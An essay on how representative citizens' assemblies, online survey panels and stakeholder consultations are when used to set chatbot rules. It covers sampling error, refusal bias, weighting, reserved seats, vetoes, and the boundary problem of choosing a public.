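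A panel that is balanced when drawn by lottery may not be balanced when it first meets, because months can pass in between and some members drop out or fail to appear. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) collected figures from 25 assemblies, 22 in Canada and three in the United States. Young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less secure housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates. The researchers suspect the cause is ordinary mishaps, such as childcare falling through, which people with less money find harder to overcome.

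Organisers usually keep alternates ready, but have to choose them before they know who will leave. Assos and colleagues use past records to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulate many possible sets of dropouts, and pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In their tests on real data, this gave better representation than common methods and needed fewer alternates. The method can't recover the perspective of the person who left, because an alternate with the same age and education may have had a very different life.

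### How online panels differ

PureSpectrum, the company that supplied Anthropic's participants, did not invite randomly chosen American households. Online panels usually consist of people who have signed up to answer surveys, and a firm fills its demographic quotas from those who respond. Adults who have never joined such a panel have no chance of being selected. Anthropic could therefore claim that its sample roughly resembled US adults on a few traits, but not that all US adults had an equal chance of selection, which the argument from political equality requires.

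Both methods rely on volunteers, but assembly members agree to give up several weekends for a public question, while survey panellists agree only to answer questions online. An online survey may therefore reach people who could never attend an assembly, and it can recruit 1,000 people cheaply. However, Spada and Peixoto warn that samples from commercial providers and social media advertisements can miss people excluded by digital divides. The organisers of a civic lottery know how many people they invited and can report how many refused, whereas the refusal rate of an online panel is hard even to define because the sample does not start from a list of the population.

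### What a hundred or a thousand people can show

Suppose for a moment that nobody refuses and organisers can draw names purely at random, which statisticians call simple random sampling. Results will still differ from the population by chance. If a share *p* of a sample of *n* people supports a rule, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin of error is widest when opinion is evenly divided. The table gives this maximum margin for several sample sizes, along with how likely small minorities are to be included.

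| Sample size | Margin of error | Chance that a 2% minority is absent | Expected members of a 1% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.5 points | 45% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 13% | 1 |
| 370 | 5.1 points | under 0.1% | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | almost zero | 10 |

A poll of 1,000 people measures the opinion of a whole country fairly well. It provides almost no information about the opinion of a 1% minority, such as the users of a particular assistive technology, because the sample would include only about ten of them, and a percentage based on ten people has a margin of error of about 31 points. The number included would also vary by chance, mostly between 4 and 16.

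An assembly of 100, the size of the council that Frazier proposes for choosing model constitutions, has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including no one from a 2% minority. It has a 27% chance of including exactly one, who would have to speak for the whole group. To be 95% sure of including at least one, the organisers would need 149 seats. They could avoid this risk by reserving a seat, but only if they knew in advance which minorities matter.

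Many real assemblies are smaller still. Spada and Peixoto found that assemblies in an OECD database had a median of 40 participants, and three-quarters had fewer than 78. Robert Dahl, the political scientist who proposed such assemblies, had imagined about 1,000. If 60% of the public supports a policy, support in random groups of 40 will typically range from 45% to 75%, so some groups would start with a majority against it.

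The number of people who answer a particular question can also be much smaller than the sample. Each of Anthropic's 1,002 participants voted on only a fraction of the statements. Even if all their votes had gone to the 275 statements that passed moderation, each would have received an average of 139 votes. An evenly divided vote among 139 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 3 for all 1,002.

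### Weighting the answers

When a survey sample is unbalanced, researchers can give some answers more weight than others. Suppose men and women each make up half the population, but 800 of 1,000 respondents are women. The researchers would give each woman a weight of 0.625 and each man a weight of 2.5, so that each sex contributes half the total.

This correction costs precision, because the result now depends heavily on 200 men. A common way to measure the loss is the *effective sample size*, which is roughly the size of the simple random sample that would give equally precise results:

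effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5² = 1,562.5. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640, and the margin of error rises from 3.1 to 3.9 points. If everyone had the same weight, the effective sample size would be 1,000.

Effective sample size measures only random error. If the 200 men in the survey differ from other men in some way nobody recorded, weighting will multiply the effect of that difference by 2.5, and the formula won't account for it.

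Weights are also difficult to use in an assembly, where members expect equal votes. Spada and Peixoto think people's idea of legitimate decision-making would have to change fundamentally before they accepted that one member's vote should count four times as much as another's. They add that some Brazilian cities had given extra weight to the budget preferences of excluded groups, but that such schemes are disappearing. Assembly organisers therefore have to use quotas to balance the membership before the meeting. Even if members did accept weights, weighting their votes would not add arguments that were missing from the discussion.

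### Do age and income stand in for values?

Conitzer and colleagues pointed out that demographic quotas help only if traits such as age and income correlate with people's opinions. They may not correlate with opinions about chatbots. Mansbridge reports similar doubts about elected bodies. The political scientist Irene Diamond found that most women in New Hampshire's legislature, which had the highest proportion of women in the country, did not see themselves as acting for women. Carol Swain concluded that electing more Black members of Congress would not necessarily improve the representation of Black Americans' interests.

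A true random sample avoids this objection because, within the margin of error, it reflects the population's values as well as its ages, even if nobody measures them. Organisers need proxies only because most people decline to take part. They can also set quotas on opinions directly. Assos and colleagues give the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. An assembly on AI could similarly balance people who use chatbots every day with people who avoid them.

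But someone has to choose the traits. In 1981, James Morone and Theodore Marmor mocked the idea of mirroring a population by asking whether it required seats for redheads and left-handers. Mansbridge's emphasis on information suggests including groups whose experience could change the discussion. Left-handers, for example, might well qualify for a discussion of scissor design. The list is much more open to dispute for a chatbot's rules, and the organisers who choose it have real influence over the result. Spada and Peixoto ask whether it should include political attitudes, personality types or previous involvement in politics. They also point out that people who know the criteria in advance can try to improve their chances of being selected by claiming a rare combination of traits.

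A panel can meet its quota for each trait and still leave out people with some combinations of traits. For example, a panel of 40 with 20 women and 20 people over 50 may include no women over 50. Spada and Peixoto calculate that organisers who divide people into five groups on each of age, income, education and region, and into two by gender, need 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250 seats to include one person of every combination. Replacing one of the five-way divisions with a trait that singles out a tenth of the population raises this to at least 2,500.

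Peixoto and Spada (2023), in *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens' assemblies and similar innovations*, criticised the claims that practitioners make. Kyle Redman, who designs and runs mini-publics, debated them in *How representative is it really?* He doubts that anyone should want a group that includes every combination of characteristics. He argued that random selection can support a claim about the whole population without including every combination, and that a group large enough to include them all could not deliberate. His first point is correct for a genuinely random sample, since pollsters don't need one respondent of every type. It is less convincing for a group of 40 volunteers, which is neither large nor truly random.

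### The people who decline

Low acceptance rates are a more serious problem than weak proxies, because it is hard to learn anything about people who don't reply. Spada and Peixoto found acceptance rates for 343 of the assemblies in the OECD's database, about half the total. The median rate was 4%, and nine out of ten assemblies had rates below 11%.

Refusal does no harm if it has nothing to do with people's opinions. If it does, the resulting error is

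bias = share who decline × (support among acceptors − support among decliners)

Suppose 4% of people accept a survey invitation, and 70% of them want a chatbot to volunteer moral advice, compared with 50% of those who decline. Support in the population is then 50.8%, but a survey of those who accept would give an estimate of about 70%, which is about 19 points too high (0.96 × 20). Recruiting 1,000 acceptors instead of 100 would shrink the margin of error but leave this bias unchanged.

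No one knows how much people who accept an invitation to an assembly usually differ from those who decline. Spada and Peixoto cite Vincent Jacquet, who found six kinds of reasons for refusing: a focus on private life, doubts about their political ability, dislike of public meetings, conflicts with other commitments, alienation from politics, and a belief that the assembly would change nothing. Several of these could plausibly affect views on AI. People who feel that politics is closed to them might also be more suspicious of technology companies, and an assembly without them might trust those companies too much.

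Redman suggests paying people properly and showing them that assemblies have an effect. He had recently proposed an Australian housing assembly that would pay members A$3,000 for eight weekend meetings. He attributes Ireland's acceptance rate, which he puts above 10%, to its assemblies' record of influence. Spada and Peixoto agree that both measures might help but think he is too optimistic about the second. In the latest data, two Irish assemblies had rates of 10% and 7.5%, while an assembly in Georgia, a country with almost no experience of them, reached 44%.

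These rates are not always comparable. For a British assembly on Brexit in 2017, organisers contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to enter the recruitment pool, so its acceptance rate could be 55% or 23%, depending on which group is counted. Making participation compulsory would not necessarily make a sample representative. US courts can compel people to serve on juries, but Spada and Peixoto cite evidence that juries still lean towards people who are white, older and more educated.

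### Whether a large majority can compensate

Redman also defends small assemblies by noting that they usually require about 80% of members to support a recommendation. On the arithmetic alone, this is a good point, because if the public were evenly split, a random group of 40 would give a particular side at least 80% support less than once in 10,000 tries.

Spada and Peixoto object that this treats an assembly as a poll. Members are supposed to influence one another, so the final vote depends on who takes part. A group might overwhelmingly choose option A when people the selection process missed would have persuaded everyone to choose B. Requiring 80% support would not correct this. A high threshold also makes change harder. If 70% of an assembly wanted to alter a chatbot's default, the proposal would fail and the company's existing rule would stay, even though only a minority preferred it.

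The objection rests on a distinction between *input representativeness*, how closely members resemble the public at the start, and *output representativeness*, how closely their conclusion matches what the whole public would decide after the same process. Adding seats improves input representativeness. To improve output representativeness, Spada and Peixoto think organisers would need to run several identical assemblies and combine the results, because a persuasive member or an early misunderstanding may sway any single group. They know of nobody who has done this. Combining results would be simplest where assemblies rank a fixed list of options, and much harder where each writes its own proposals.

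By the end of the exchange, Redman accepts that assemblies are "broadly representative" but not statistically so. That is fair if "broadly" means that the members match the public on the traits in the quotas. Spada and Peixoto would claim less. They think organisers should justify an assembly by the particular failure of inclusion it corrects, or by its resistance to domination. They also note that the one study they know of comparing random recruitment with an open invitation in similar processes found little difference in inclusiveness.

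Low acceptance weakens even the claim about domination. A lobby whose members make up 1% of the population would supply about 20% of the volunteers if all its members accepted their invitations and only 4% of everyone else did. It would then hold about 20 seats in a 100-seat assembly, unless the quotas happened to exclude its members. If only a fifth of its members accepted, it would hold about five. Both numbers are far above the lobby's share of the population, but far below what it might achieve in an open online vote, where it could bring all its members and most other people would not take part.

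## When should affected people and stakeholders have a guaranteed voice?

A random sample of the public gives everyone the same chance of being heard, however much a decision matters to them. For some rules this seems wrong. Suppose a company is considering whether to forbid its chatbot from ever describing the people in a photograph. Most users would lose a minor convenience and gain some privacy. Blind people who rely on the chatbot to describe family photographs would lose much more, but a random sample would include few of them, so their votes would hardly affect the result.

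People who want to guarantee an affected group a voice usually appeal to justice or to knowledge. The argument from justice is that people with more at stake have a stronger claim to influence a decision. The argument from knowledge is that people who suffer a harm recognise it where others miss it. Advocates often make both arguments at once, but the first supports giving people power over the result, while the second supports listening to them.

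### Larger stakes, larger say

The *all-affected principle* is the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, attributes its appeal to the basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because otherwise they are subject to forces they can't control. The principle can also exclude people whose interests aren't affected. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) starts from a version in which a person should have a say if *and only if* the decision affects her interests.

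In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. They define a stake as the difference the decision makes to a person's interests, which they judge by human flourishing rather than money. Feeling strongly about an issue does not give anyone a larger stake. They think equal votes suit national elections, where citizens' stakes are roughly comparable. But where stakes are plainly unequal, they consider equal votes disrespectful, because people who are barely affected can overrule people whose lives will change.

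Angell and Huseby give an example with three voters and three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different voter, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two votes to one, and nobody gets what they care about most. If votes are weighted by stakes, all three pass. Angell and Huseby conclude that weighting gives people more control over their own lives.

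Brighouse and Fleurbaey also offer a mathematical argument. When people choose between options *x* and *y*, each person's vote would have the weight

weight of person *i* = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

where Iᵢ(x) measures how well option *x* serves that person's interests, and f is a function that can give extra importance to the interests of people who are badly off. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the winner will be the option with the higher total of f across the population. Suppose, leaving f aside, that a rule benefits 97 people by one unit each and costs three people 40 units each. Equal votes would pass it by 97 to 3. Weighted votes would reject it by 120 to 97, and it would indeed have done more harm than good.

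Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed when organisers can estimate people's stakes, because organisers often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. This is plausible for the photograph rule. A sighted engineer can tell that it matters to blind users, but might guess wrongly about which descriptions they would give up for privacy.

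### What affected people notice

Huang and colleagues' paper on Collective Constitutional AI begins with the argument from knowledge, though they recruited a cross-section of Americans. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, thinks the argument should decide whom developers ask. She wants developers to begin with the people a system is most likely to harm because of their identity, profession or economic position. She does not claim that these people represent everyone, but she expects them to suggest specific changes, whereas consultations with random samples often produce abstract opinions and may dilute the concerns of people with the most at stake.

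Young also expects those changes to protect everyone else. This is often reasonable because a safeguard designed for the most vulnerable user may help other users too. But interests can conflict. For example, letting a chatbot describe photographs helps blind users but somewhat reduces the privacy of the people pictured. Young acknowledges that methods that rely on long partnerships with particular communities are hard to apply to commercial AI, which reaches countless communities.

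*How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) criticises the assumption that participants must be representative. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to guide AI. It defined a democratic process as one in which "a broadly representative group" deliberates and decides, and asked for experiments with at least 500 people. Moats and Ganguly found that only one team, Inclusive AI, specifically sought out groups that a representative sample might neglect, namely disabled people in the United States and people from the Global South. They accept that these groups are not statistically representative, but argue that including them corrects a political imbalance in who gets to shape technology.

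They also describe a small exercise they ran, in which teachers in Kolkata asked ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected the teachers to object to culturally Western examples, such as a sentence about a quick brown fox. A teacher replied that this would not be a problem, because the school tried to expose students to many different scenarios. One of the teachers worried that if ChatGPT produced similar questions across the country, students would learn to predict them. The researchers had not thought of this, and they attribute their mistaken expectation to their academic background.

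This was one informal session with people the researchers found through personal contacts, but it shows how an open question can bring up a problem that a list of principles would have left out. It is weaker evidence for asking the most affected people, because the teachers noticed the problem by knowing the job and having just tried the tool on it. Their students might have been more affected by predictable quizzes but less likely to complain about them.

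### Rules from four American communities

Google DeepMind's *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) was a more systematic attempt. Between December 2022 and March 2023, it held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans from historically marginalised groups, two each with women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians.

The researchers first asked experts to list kinds of offensive speech aimed at each group. They used a language model to generate conversations on these themes, then chose ones that were neither harmless nor obviously hateful. Participants rated the chatbot's replies individually and discussed them for 90 minutes with a professional moderator. Two researchers turned the comments into rules. For example, when a participant complained that an answer seemed judgmental and mean, the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgmental towards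 the user. They merged similar rules, leaving 38, and outside experts checked that these were faithful to what participants had said.

Bergman and colleagues compared the result with rules developers had written for three chatbots: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted every rule into one or more of ten categories. The table shows what share of each list's labels went to each of the categories that differed most.

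| Category | Communities | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble (admits uncertainty, avoids assumptions) | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Respects rights, including privacy | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

The discussions explain some of these preferences, because participants objected to answers that a developer could easily have approved as polite and harmless. In one conversation, a chatbot told a software engineer from a rural part of Southeast Asia that five years in industry had made him ineligible for a scholarship. One participant worried that such a hasty answer could discourage someone from further study. In another conversation, a chatbot attributed the under-representation of African Americans in technology to a lack of access to computers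 and the internet. A participant called this partly correct but incomplete, because state administrations did not give Black schools the same services.

The comparison is less useful for showing what marginalised people want in general. The participants were reacting to conversations about offensive speech, so it isn't surprising that they proposed no rules about long-term dangers from AI. They proposed no rule about privacy either, but that doesn't mean they would have given up their privacy. The researchers also did not run the same sessions with a cross-section of Americans. Anthropic's cross-section, too, put more emphasis on impartiality than the company's own constitution did, so this preference may be common among people who don't work for AI companies.

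These also may not have been the most affected people. Bergman and colleagues selected participants by demographic group, not by whether a chatbot's answers had harmed them. Angell and Huseby distinguish being affected by a decision from being disadvantaged. They argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey confuse the two, and that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view could give a badly off person whom a decision barely affects a larger stake than a well-off person whose life depends on it. This criticism seems unfair, since in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula a person's weight falls towards zero as the effect of the decision does. But the distinction is useful, because a wealthy blind lawyer has a large stake in the photograph rule, while a poor sighted person may have almost none.

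Later projects have given communities more influence over the questions. *CALMA* (2025) describes a process, tried with two populations, in which a community develops its own criteria for judging a model's answers instead of using criteria set by researchers. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) applies a similar idea to healthcare chatbots. Community members supply data and work with specialists to decide what a test should measure. This division of labour is sensible in medicine, since patients may recognise unusable answers and doctors dangerous ones.

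### Affected people, advocates and companies

"Stakeholder" is a broad term. A meeting of stakeholders on the photograph rule might include blind users, a charity for blind people, and a company that sells a photo app built on the model, all with quite different claims to be there.

Blind users have a personal stake and first-hand knowledge. The charity has a stake only through the people it serves, but it may know more than any single user because it hears from thousands of them. *Come to us first* (2024), an interview study of community organisations that work with technologists on social projects, reports that technical teams often lack knowledge of both the subject and the local community. The organisations' members wanted to lead such projects and to have a working relationship before any project began. These findings are a good reason to pay a charity for its expertise and involve it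 early. Whether it should also vote on its clients' behalf depends on whether they have authorised it to, or could remove it if they disliked what it said.

The company has a financial interest in the decision and useful knowledge, for example about what a safeguard would cost or whether it is technically possible, but neither gives it a strong claim to a guaranteed vote. Its financial interest counts as a stake in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's sense only where the decision also affects people's lives, such as those of employees who might lose their jobs. They also reject the idea that technical expertise entitles anyone to formal power, because an expert may know how to achieve a goal without understanding other people's interests or wanting to serve them. Experts who give convincing reasons will influence the result anyway through the people they persuade.

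Large companies also have influence before a consultation begins. Brighouse and Fleurbaey list several ways of gaining power that they consider illegitimate when unequal, including reputation, manipulation, threats and the strength of organised groups. In principle, they would count this power as part of a person's proportional share, but they don't know how to measure it and recommend limiting it directly where possible. For a consultation on AI, this suggests inviting companies to present evidence and answer questions without giving them seats as members. A developer running the consultation needs a seat even less, because it usually keeps the final decision.

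### A food charity that weighted its votes

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let different kinds of stakeholders build a system together and vote with unequal weights. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to recipient organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff had been choosing the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Shorter drives were easier for volunteers, but donors were often in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest recipient could leave out places with greater need.

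The researchers recruited 23 people from among the donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff. They showed each person pairs of possible recipients that differed in travel time, poverty rate, time since their last donation and other factors, and asked which should get the food. A program estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor from 40 or more of these choices. Participants who continued could also write their own scoring rules, compare them with the program's model, and choose whichever better represented their views.

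The system then used the resulting models to vote on behalf of the people who had made them. For every donation, each model ranked all possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings using the Borda count, a points-based voting method. A member of staff made the final choice from the top 12. In tests on past donations, the system distributed food more fairly than the staff had, without making deliveries less efficient.

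The participants also discussed how much each group's votes should count, and all but one thought it should depend on the group's role. According to *WeBuildAI*, their average answer gave 46% of the voting power to 412 Food Rescue's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the voting power. If the five recipient representatives who completed the study split their group's share equally, each had about 5%.

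Participants gave the staff more weight because the staff managed the operation and knew most about it, not because they had the most at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this kind of reason. The people who would eat the food had the most basic interest in the decision but no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally didn't know how the food reached them, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to relying on volunteers. They planned to recruit more people from minorities in future.

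Still, the participants had more influence than usual. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 research papers that called their approach participatory, and found that most of the projects consulted stakeholders about particular settings but did not let them make important design decisions.

### What each tool changes

Organisers who want to guarantee a group a voice can do so in several ways, and an invented example shows how much these differ. Suppose the photograph rule has 20% support among blind people and others with very poor sight, who make up 3% of the population, and 80% support among everyone else. In the whole population, support is

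0.97 × 0.80 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.782

or about 78%. The people with the most to lose have almost no effect on this number.

*Oversampling* means recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 30 of the affected people, so the estimate of 20% support among them would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 300 of them, the margin would fall to about 4.5 points. When the organisers estimate national opinion, they weight the group back down to 3%, so overall support is still 78%. With oversampling, the company can therefore learn reliably that the affected people object, but it is still free to ignore them.

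*Reserved seats* are places set aside for a group whatever its share of the population. If affected people have 30 seats in an assembly of 100, support falls to 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.62, and the rule still passes. In general, if affected people hold a share *s* of the seats, support is 0.8 − 0.6*s*, so if nobody changes their mind, they need at least half the seats to prevent a majority.

But members of an assembly can persuade one another, and reserved seats make this easier for affected people because more of them are there to explain the problem and they have fewer votes to win over. With 30 reserved seats, 62 members start in favour of the rule, and 12 of them would have to change sides to deny it a majority. If affected people held only three seats, about 28 would have to. Affected people could provide some of the same benefit by giving *testimony* to a representative assembly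 without joining it. Testimony can convey the essential facts, but witnesses can't correct misunderstandings that come up after they leave.

A *separate panel* lets affected people work out their position without being outnumbered. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) reports that EU-CIEMBLY, a European research project on citizens' assemblies, is testing such a panel for people across Europe who are deeply affected by housing insecurity. In the photograph case, a separate panel would reject the rule and a general one would approve it. Someone would then have to choose between them, and if the company chooses, the separate panel has no more power than the witnesses did.

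*Weighted votes* can change the result, but only if the weights are very unequal. For the two groups to have equal weight, each affected person's vote would have to count as about 32 ordinary votes (0.97/0.03). This might be justified if the rule mattered 32 times as much to them, but few organisers could defend such an exact figure.

A less intrusive option, which doesn't require anyone to measure people's stakes, is to give everybody the same total voting power and let them use it on the decisions that matter to them. Angell and Huseby discuss a proposal of this kind by the political theorists Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca. Suppose people were voting on 75 principles, the number in the constitution written by Anthropic's public sample. If blind participants used all their votes on the photograph rule and everyone else spread theirs evenly, each blind person would have 75 times the influence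 of a sighted one on that rule, and the rule would fail. But a person with large stakes in ten rules would have to divide the same number of votes among all ten, which is part of why Angell and Huseby think voting power should depend on each decision separately. An organised lobby could also tell its members to use all their votes on one rule.

A *veto* lets a group block a decision. One form is a double majority, which requires more than half of the general group and more than half of the affected group to agree. The photograph rule would then fail, because only 20% of affected people support it.

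| Tool | What affected people gain | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | A reliable measure of their opinion | 78% support |
| Testimony | A chance to inform the assembly | 78% support, unless minds change |
| 30 reserved seats in 100 | Members who take part throughout | 62% support, unless minds change |
| Separate panel | A recommendation of their own | One panel approves it and the other rejects it |
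| Weighted votes | More power for each voter | Fails if each vote counts for more than about 32 |
| Double majority | Power to block | Fails |

Raising the threshold for everyone could have a similar effect. If the assembly required two-thirds support, the 30 members in reserved seats could stop the rule. But any other third of the members could then block a proposal too, even if they had little at stake.

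A veto on new rules lets people block changes but not revise existing rules. If a chatbot already refuses to describe photographs, blind users need influence over the agenda to get that default reconsidered. EU-CIEMBLY's local pilot in Colchester, England, which ended in early 2026, let affected communities shape the assembly's agenda from the start. A company could similarly promise a public vote on any default that a panel of affected people wanted to challenge.

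The case for a veto is strongest when a rule would seriously harm a small group and bring everyone else only a minor benefit. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) describes a community where most people want a heavily polluting factory by a river and those who live at the site object. A simple vote would approve the factory. The paper recommends deliberation, in the hope of finding terms that everyone can accept. That is worth trying first, but if it fails, the residents can still be outvoted.

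### Deciding who is affected

The rule in this example affects anyone a stranger might photograph, as well as blind people. A woman hiding from a violent former partner could have more at stake than any blind user if a chatbot's description might help him recognise her. If organisers gave a veto only to the first group that came to mind, they could put her in danger.

The all-affected principle is generally hard to apply because almost any decision affects a great many people slightly, and who is affected can depend on which options are under discussion. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that only Goodin's very broad reading of the principle is coherent, and that on this reading it can no longer serve its original purpose of showing where to draw the boundaries of a decision-making group. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that Goodin accepts the apparent implication that everyone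 in the world should be included, which matters for products used in many countries.

The proportional version makes broad inclusion less absurd, because people with tiny stakes would have very little power. It also makes it more important to measure those stakes. Angell and Huseby concede that an official body might find it very hard to collect the necessary information, and that doing so might invade people's privacy. A company that asked participants about their disabilities and experience of violence to calculate voting weights would probably do more harm than good.

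Organisers could use a rough method to identify affected groups, asking which would suffer a serious loss if the rule passed and which if it failed. They could then publish the list and let people argue that they belong on it. Organisers can reserve seats for several of these groups without working out exactly how much weight each deserves. Granting a veto requires more confidence, because a mistake about who should hold it can decide the outcome.

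### Speaking for a group

Members of an affected group may disagree, as in the invented example, where one in five affected people support the rule. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the four communities they chose are large and varied. Twelve women cannot speak for half the country.

Organisers could choose members of the group by lottery, with quotas for relevant differences. For the photograph rule, they could balance people born blind with people who lost their sight later, and regular chatbot users with people who avoid chatbots. A lottery prevents any single organisation from controlling who speaks, but it requires a list of people to draw from, which small groups often lack. Without one, organisers may have to recruit through charities and clinics, which will mostly reach people already in contact with them.

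The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes practitioners who want more participation than their constraints allow, and who use human stand-ins or algorithmic proxies to represent stakeholders, with potentially serious drawbacks. The models in WeBuildAI were a relatively careful form of proxy, since each participant trained, examined and approved their own. A language model told to answer as a blind person would lack that approval, and would be most likely to miss what only blind people know.

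Participants can also feel used. *Envisioning Communities* warns that participation becomes exploitative when researchers take what they need from a community without paying its members or building a lasting relationship. A disability group that has explained the same problem to five companies and seen no change has good reason to refuse when another company asks.

### Organised interests and unequal votes

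Once seats are reserved for stakeholders, organised interests will try to fill them. A trade association might claim to speak for small businesses, or a company might fund a patients' group that shares its views. Random selection from the whole population provides some protection against this, and reserving seats weakens that protection. Organisers can restore most of it by filling the reserved seats with affected individuals chosen by lot and hearing from organisations as witnesses who must disclose their funding. This would sometimes be unfair to a good charity that knows more than the individuals do, but the charity could still testify.

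Some philosophers object to unequal voting power even when nobody abuses it. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes Niko Kolodny's principle that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say." If one person's vote counts twice as much as another's, the first seems to have power over the second, and a society run entirely this way might be a hierarchy. The article argues that weights that reflect different stakes need not create such a hierarchy. This argument is most convincing when the weights change from one decision to the next. A blind person might have extra votes on image descriptions, and a nurse on medical advice, without either having a higher rank.

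Equal votes can also produce lasting inequality. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that institutions that restrain majorities can be democratic, because majority rule doesn't give members of a persistent minority real political equality. The blind participants in the example have the same formal vote as everyone else, but it gives them little influence if they are outvoted on every rule that matters to them.

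The public might not accept unequal votes. Spada and Peixoto doubted that assembly members would, but nearly all of the participants in WeBuildAI wanted them. Those participants were about 15 people discussing a food charity whose staff they knew and trusted. Voters might be less willing to accept weights proposed by an AI company.

### Children

Surveys and assemblies that recruit only adults, as Anthropic did for its public sample, leave out children, who have a large stake in how chatbots behave. Children may use a chatbot for homework or for advice about a friendship, and they will live with the effects of these systems for longer than the adults who vote on them. Oversampling can't correct this if nobody under 18 is eligible.

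Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept age limits on voting, although they know age is an imperfect measure of competence. Most children acquire the relevant abilities at similar ages, so the limit doesn't stigmatise anyone, and getting a right a little too late is less dangerous than getting it too early. But children who can't vote still have a stake, so Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose giving them power in proportion to their competence and having trustees, people likely to take proper account of the children's interests, exercise the rest.

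Parents are not always the best trustees of their children's interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think parents are well placed to judge their own child's short-term interests but have no special insight into children's long-term political interests. They suggest that the whole electorate should represent children on the main political issues. On this view, a sample of adults could represent children reasonably well if the organisers asked its members to consider what would be good for children as well as for themselves.

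A representative sample of adults would be a poor source of information about how children use chatbots. Few adults know what teenagers ask chatbots in private, and teenagers may be especially unwilling to tell their parents. For a rule on whether a chatbot should alert parents when a child mentions self-harm, organisers could hear privately from teenagers, with appropriate safeguards, and reserve seats for child psychologists, teachers and young adults who recently used chatbots as children. Young adults would be particularly useful because they are old enough to vote and still remember what they would have kept secret.

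## Should the public be Americans, users or everyone in the world?

Reserved seats and vetoes change the balance of power within a process, but by then someone has already chosen which public it is meant to represent. Anthropic chose US adults in 2023. It could have drawn the same number of people from Claude's users or from the world's population.

### A vote can't settle who may vote

If Anthropic had put this choice to a vote, it would first have had to decide who could take part. Americans or users might well have voted to consult their own group. A preliminary vote on who could vote would raise the same question, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) quotes Robert Dahl's complaint that almost all the great political philosophers who wrote about democracy had neglected it.

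The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought each people should decide for itself who belongs to it. Robert Dahl objected that Britain would then have counted as a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote. The same objection applies to a company that picks a convenient public and calls the result democratic. A vote can't justify the company's choice of public, so the company needs some other reason for it.

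Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, lists three main answers. The *all-affected principle* gives a say to everyone a decision affects. The *all-subjected principle* gives a say to everyone the decision binds, as a law binds the people who must obey it. The *affinity principle* gives a say to people who share a nationality, society or culture. It fits a national public most easily, but Valentini considers it the weakest of the three, and the other two are hard to limit to one country.

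Robert Goodin argues that the all-affected principle should include virtually everyone in the world, because it is otherwise circular. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. A company, for example, can't identify "the people affected by our new rule" before it has a rule. Goodin avoids this problem by including anyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any possible question. The all-subjected principle seems narrower, but it may also include foreigners. Arash Abizadeh argues that a state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so the state must justify them to both.

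### The case for asking Americans

Americans don't need to be more affected than other people for a company to have good reason to ask them. The strongest argument is about who can act on the answer, and it has three premises:

1. Public input is worth most when someone can make a company follow it.
2. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American companies, so US law can bind them.
3. Americans share a legislature, courts and agencies that could turn a panel's conclusions into laws or contract terms, and the world as a whole has nothing comparable.

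A national sample is also practical because survey firms already recruit Americans and organisers can compare the sample with the census. The second premise doesn't fully hold, since US law has much less power over developers in China, but it does hold for the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude.

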